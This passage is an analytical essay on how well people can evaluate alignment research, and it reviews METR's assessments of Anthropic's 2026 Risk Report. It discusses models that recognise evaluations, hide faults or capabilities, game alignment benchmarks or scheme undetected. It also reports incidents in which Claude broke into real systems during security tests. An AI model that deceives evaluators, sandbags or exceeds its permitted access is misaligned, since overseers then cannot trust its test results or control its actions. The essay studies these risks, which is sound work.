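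Combining the answers is more of a conceptual problem. Existing protocols assume this step is simple, but a judge who evaluated each of the five studies correctly could still multiply the results and get 1 in 3,700. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on one another. These may help with the dependencies people know about. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest reducing the amount to combine. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and developers would score these by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions.

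### How much alignment research can people evaluate?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful. He sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new predictions and whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can't rely on experiments or proofs and have to judge claims just by thinking about them. Carlsmith considers humanity's record there much weaker than in the other two. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating.

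Reviewers can examine either a piece of research or the process that produced it. AI assistants can help them examine the research, but Carlsmith finds it hard to see how they could help average online gig workers evaluate new work in string theory. In such cases, people would have to study the AI that did the research instead. They could test it on problems they can judge and use its behaviour and internal workings to predict how it will do on problems they can't.

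Carlsmith thinks people should try to automate alignment research even though these methods may fail. If AI speeds up capabilities research while alignment depends on slow and scarce human researchers, alignment will probably fall behind. An AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts is also no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could build the researcher too. Such a system could start with empirical work, including tests of the evaluation methods that conceptual work needs. Even a failed attempt might produce evidence of danger that persuades people to slow down.

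He also takes some comfort that poor evaluation holds back the automation of other research, which gives companies commercial reasons to improve it. The comfort is limited because errors in other research may matter less and the improvements could come too late. He considers other possible limits too, calling shortages of data, time, compute, staff and hard work extremely serious and admitting that he has no clever response to them.

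Carlsmith and the UK researchers mainly disagree about how much fuzzy judgement normal science can handle. Suppose an experiment removes a planted fault from a model. Reviewers can check the code, repeat the experiment and confirm that the fault is gone, as in any other science. But repeating the experiment won't show whether the same method would work on a model that hides its faults, so reviewers have to judge that separately. People may therefore be able to evaluate nearly every paper on its own and still be wrong about what the papers imply together.

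### Institutions as the main barrier

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes what it calls the "big" claim, the hope that alignment research will keep pace with more capable models. Some forecasters have inferred from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that progress depends on institutional capacity, which more capable models do not create automatically.

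If a project needs six weeks of research and then four weeks of approvals and review, a team working on one project at a time can complete about four in a critical period of only nine months. If AI makes the research instantaneous, the team can still complete only about ten, because each project still needs four weeks of approvals and review. To do much better, the organisation would have to review work faster or run many reviews at the same time.

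Several events at AI companies fit the institutional argument. OpenAI's managers refused its Superalignment team's requests for chips, and a cleverer team could not have prevented that. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of that name, describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological risks that went unnoticed for eleven months. A more capable model would have helped only if somebody had told it to look for such gaps.

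But good institutions can only act on the evidence they have. A company with a generous safety budget, independent reviewers and leaders willing to cancel a release will still release a model if its five studies appear to put the risk at 1 in 3,700. The term "institutional capacity" can also cover so much that it explains very little. Staff, chips and access to models already count as execution, and AI agents can do some of the checking that institutions lack the people to do. The institutional argument is most persuasive about decisions that remain with people, such as who may see the evidence and who can stop a release.

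### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 attempts an overall safety assessment. It raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It supports the rating with eight claims, one of which is that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support that claim. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and an examination of the actual training each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

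The conclusion is stronger than any of its four parts could support alone, so it depends on how independent they are. If Anthropic's tests failed to detect misalignment in earlier models, both the good record of those models and the new assessment could be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, a limitation that concerns the assumption the five studies shared. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but that review is hardly independent.

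Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its claims but had no separate evidence to check it against.

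Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

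It makes sense to trust evidence of limited capabilities more than evidence of good behaviour. A model that keeps failing at a task despite its developers' best efforts to help it succeed probably can't do the task, whereas a model that behaves well in a test may be aligned or may have recognised the test. A model could also hide its abilities, which is why one of Anthropic's eight claims is that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely. But limited capabilities are reassuring only while they last. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied on them, and the models of 2026 could do far more.

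Greater access did not remove the uncertainty about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which ought to be easier to measure than a hidden objective. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to put it together. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

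Readers could not judge for themselves either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. A better measurement method would not remove that obstacle.

### Is better measurement an idea or something to build?

Some measurement problems need only engineering. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered only when they were assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million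 that this flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This required a wider search and a reason to do it, and no new concept. But Anthropic knew what it was looking for, and internet access leaves recognisable traces. Researchers haven't agreed on what traces scheming leaves, so a wider search would not necessarily find it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. For example, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove, so investigators should focus on producing more and better evidence, and publish as much of it as possible. Much of this work is execution, but it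 also requires ideas, because Cotra wants investigators to come up with hypotheses about risk and creative ways to test them.

Improving measurement takes both ideas and execution, so measurement doesn't replace them as an explanation of what limits progress. Building benchmarks, searching transcripts and running blind audits are execution. A rule for combining correlated evidence would be an idea, as would a theory of when good behaviour in tests carries over to situations where an AI has real power.

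Good measurement is scarcer for some alignment problems than for others. People could see that InstructGPT's answers were better than GPT-3's, but it is much harder to judge whether a very capable model is hiding something. Audits of models with planted faults, like Anthropic's in 2025, measure only how well auditors detect the kinds of fault people know how to plant.
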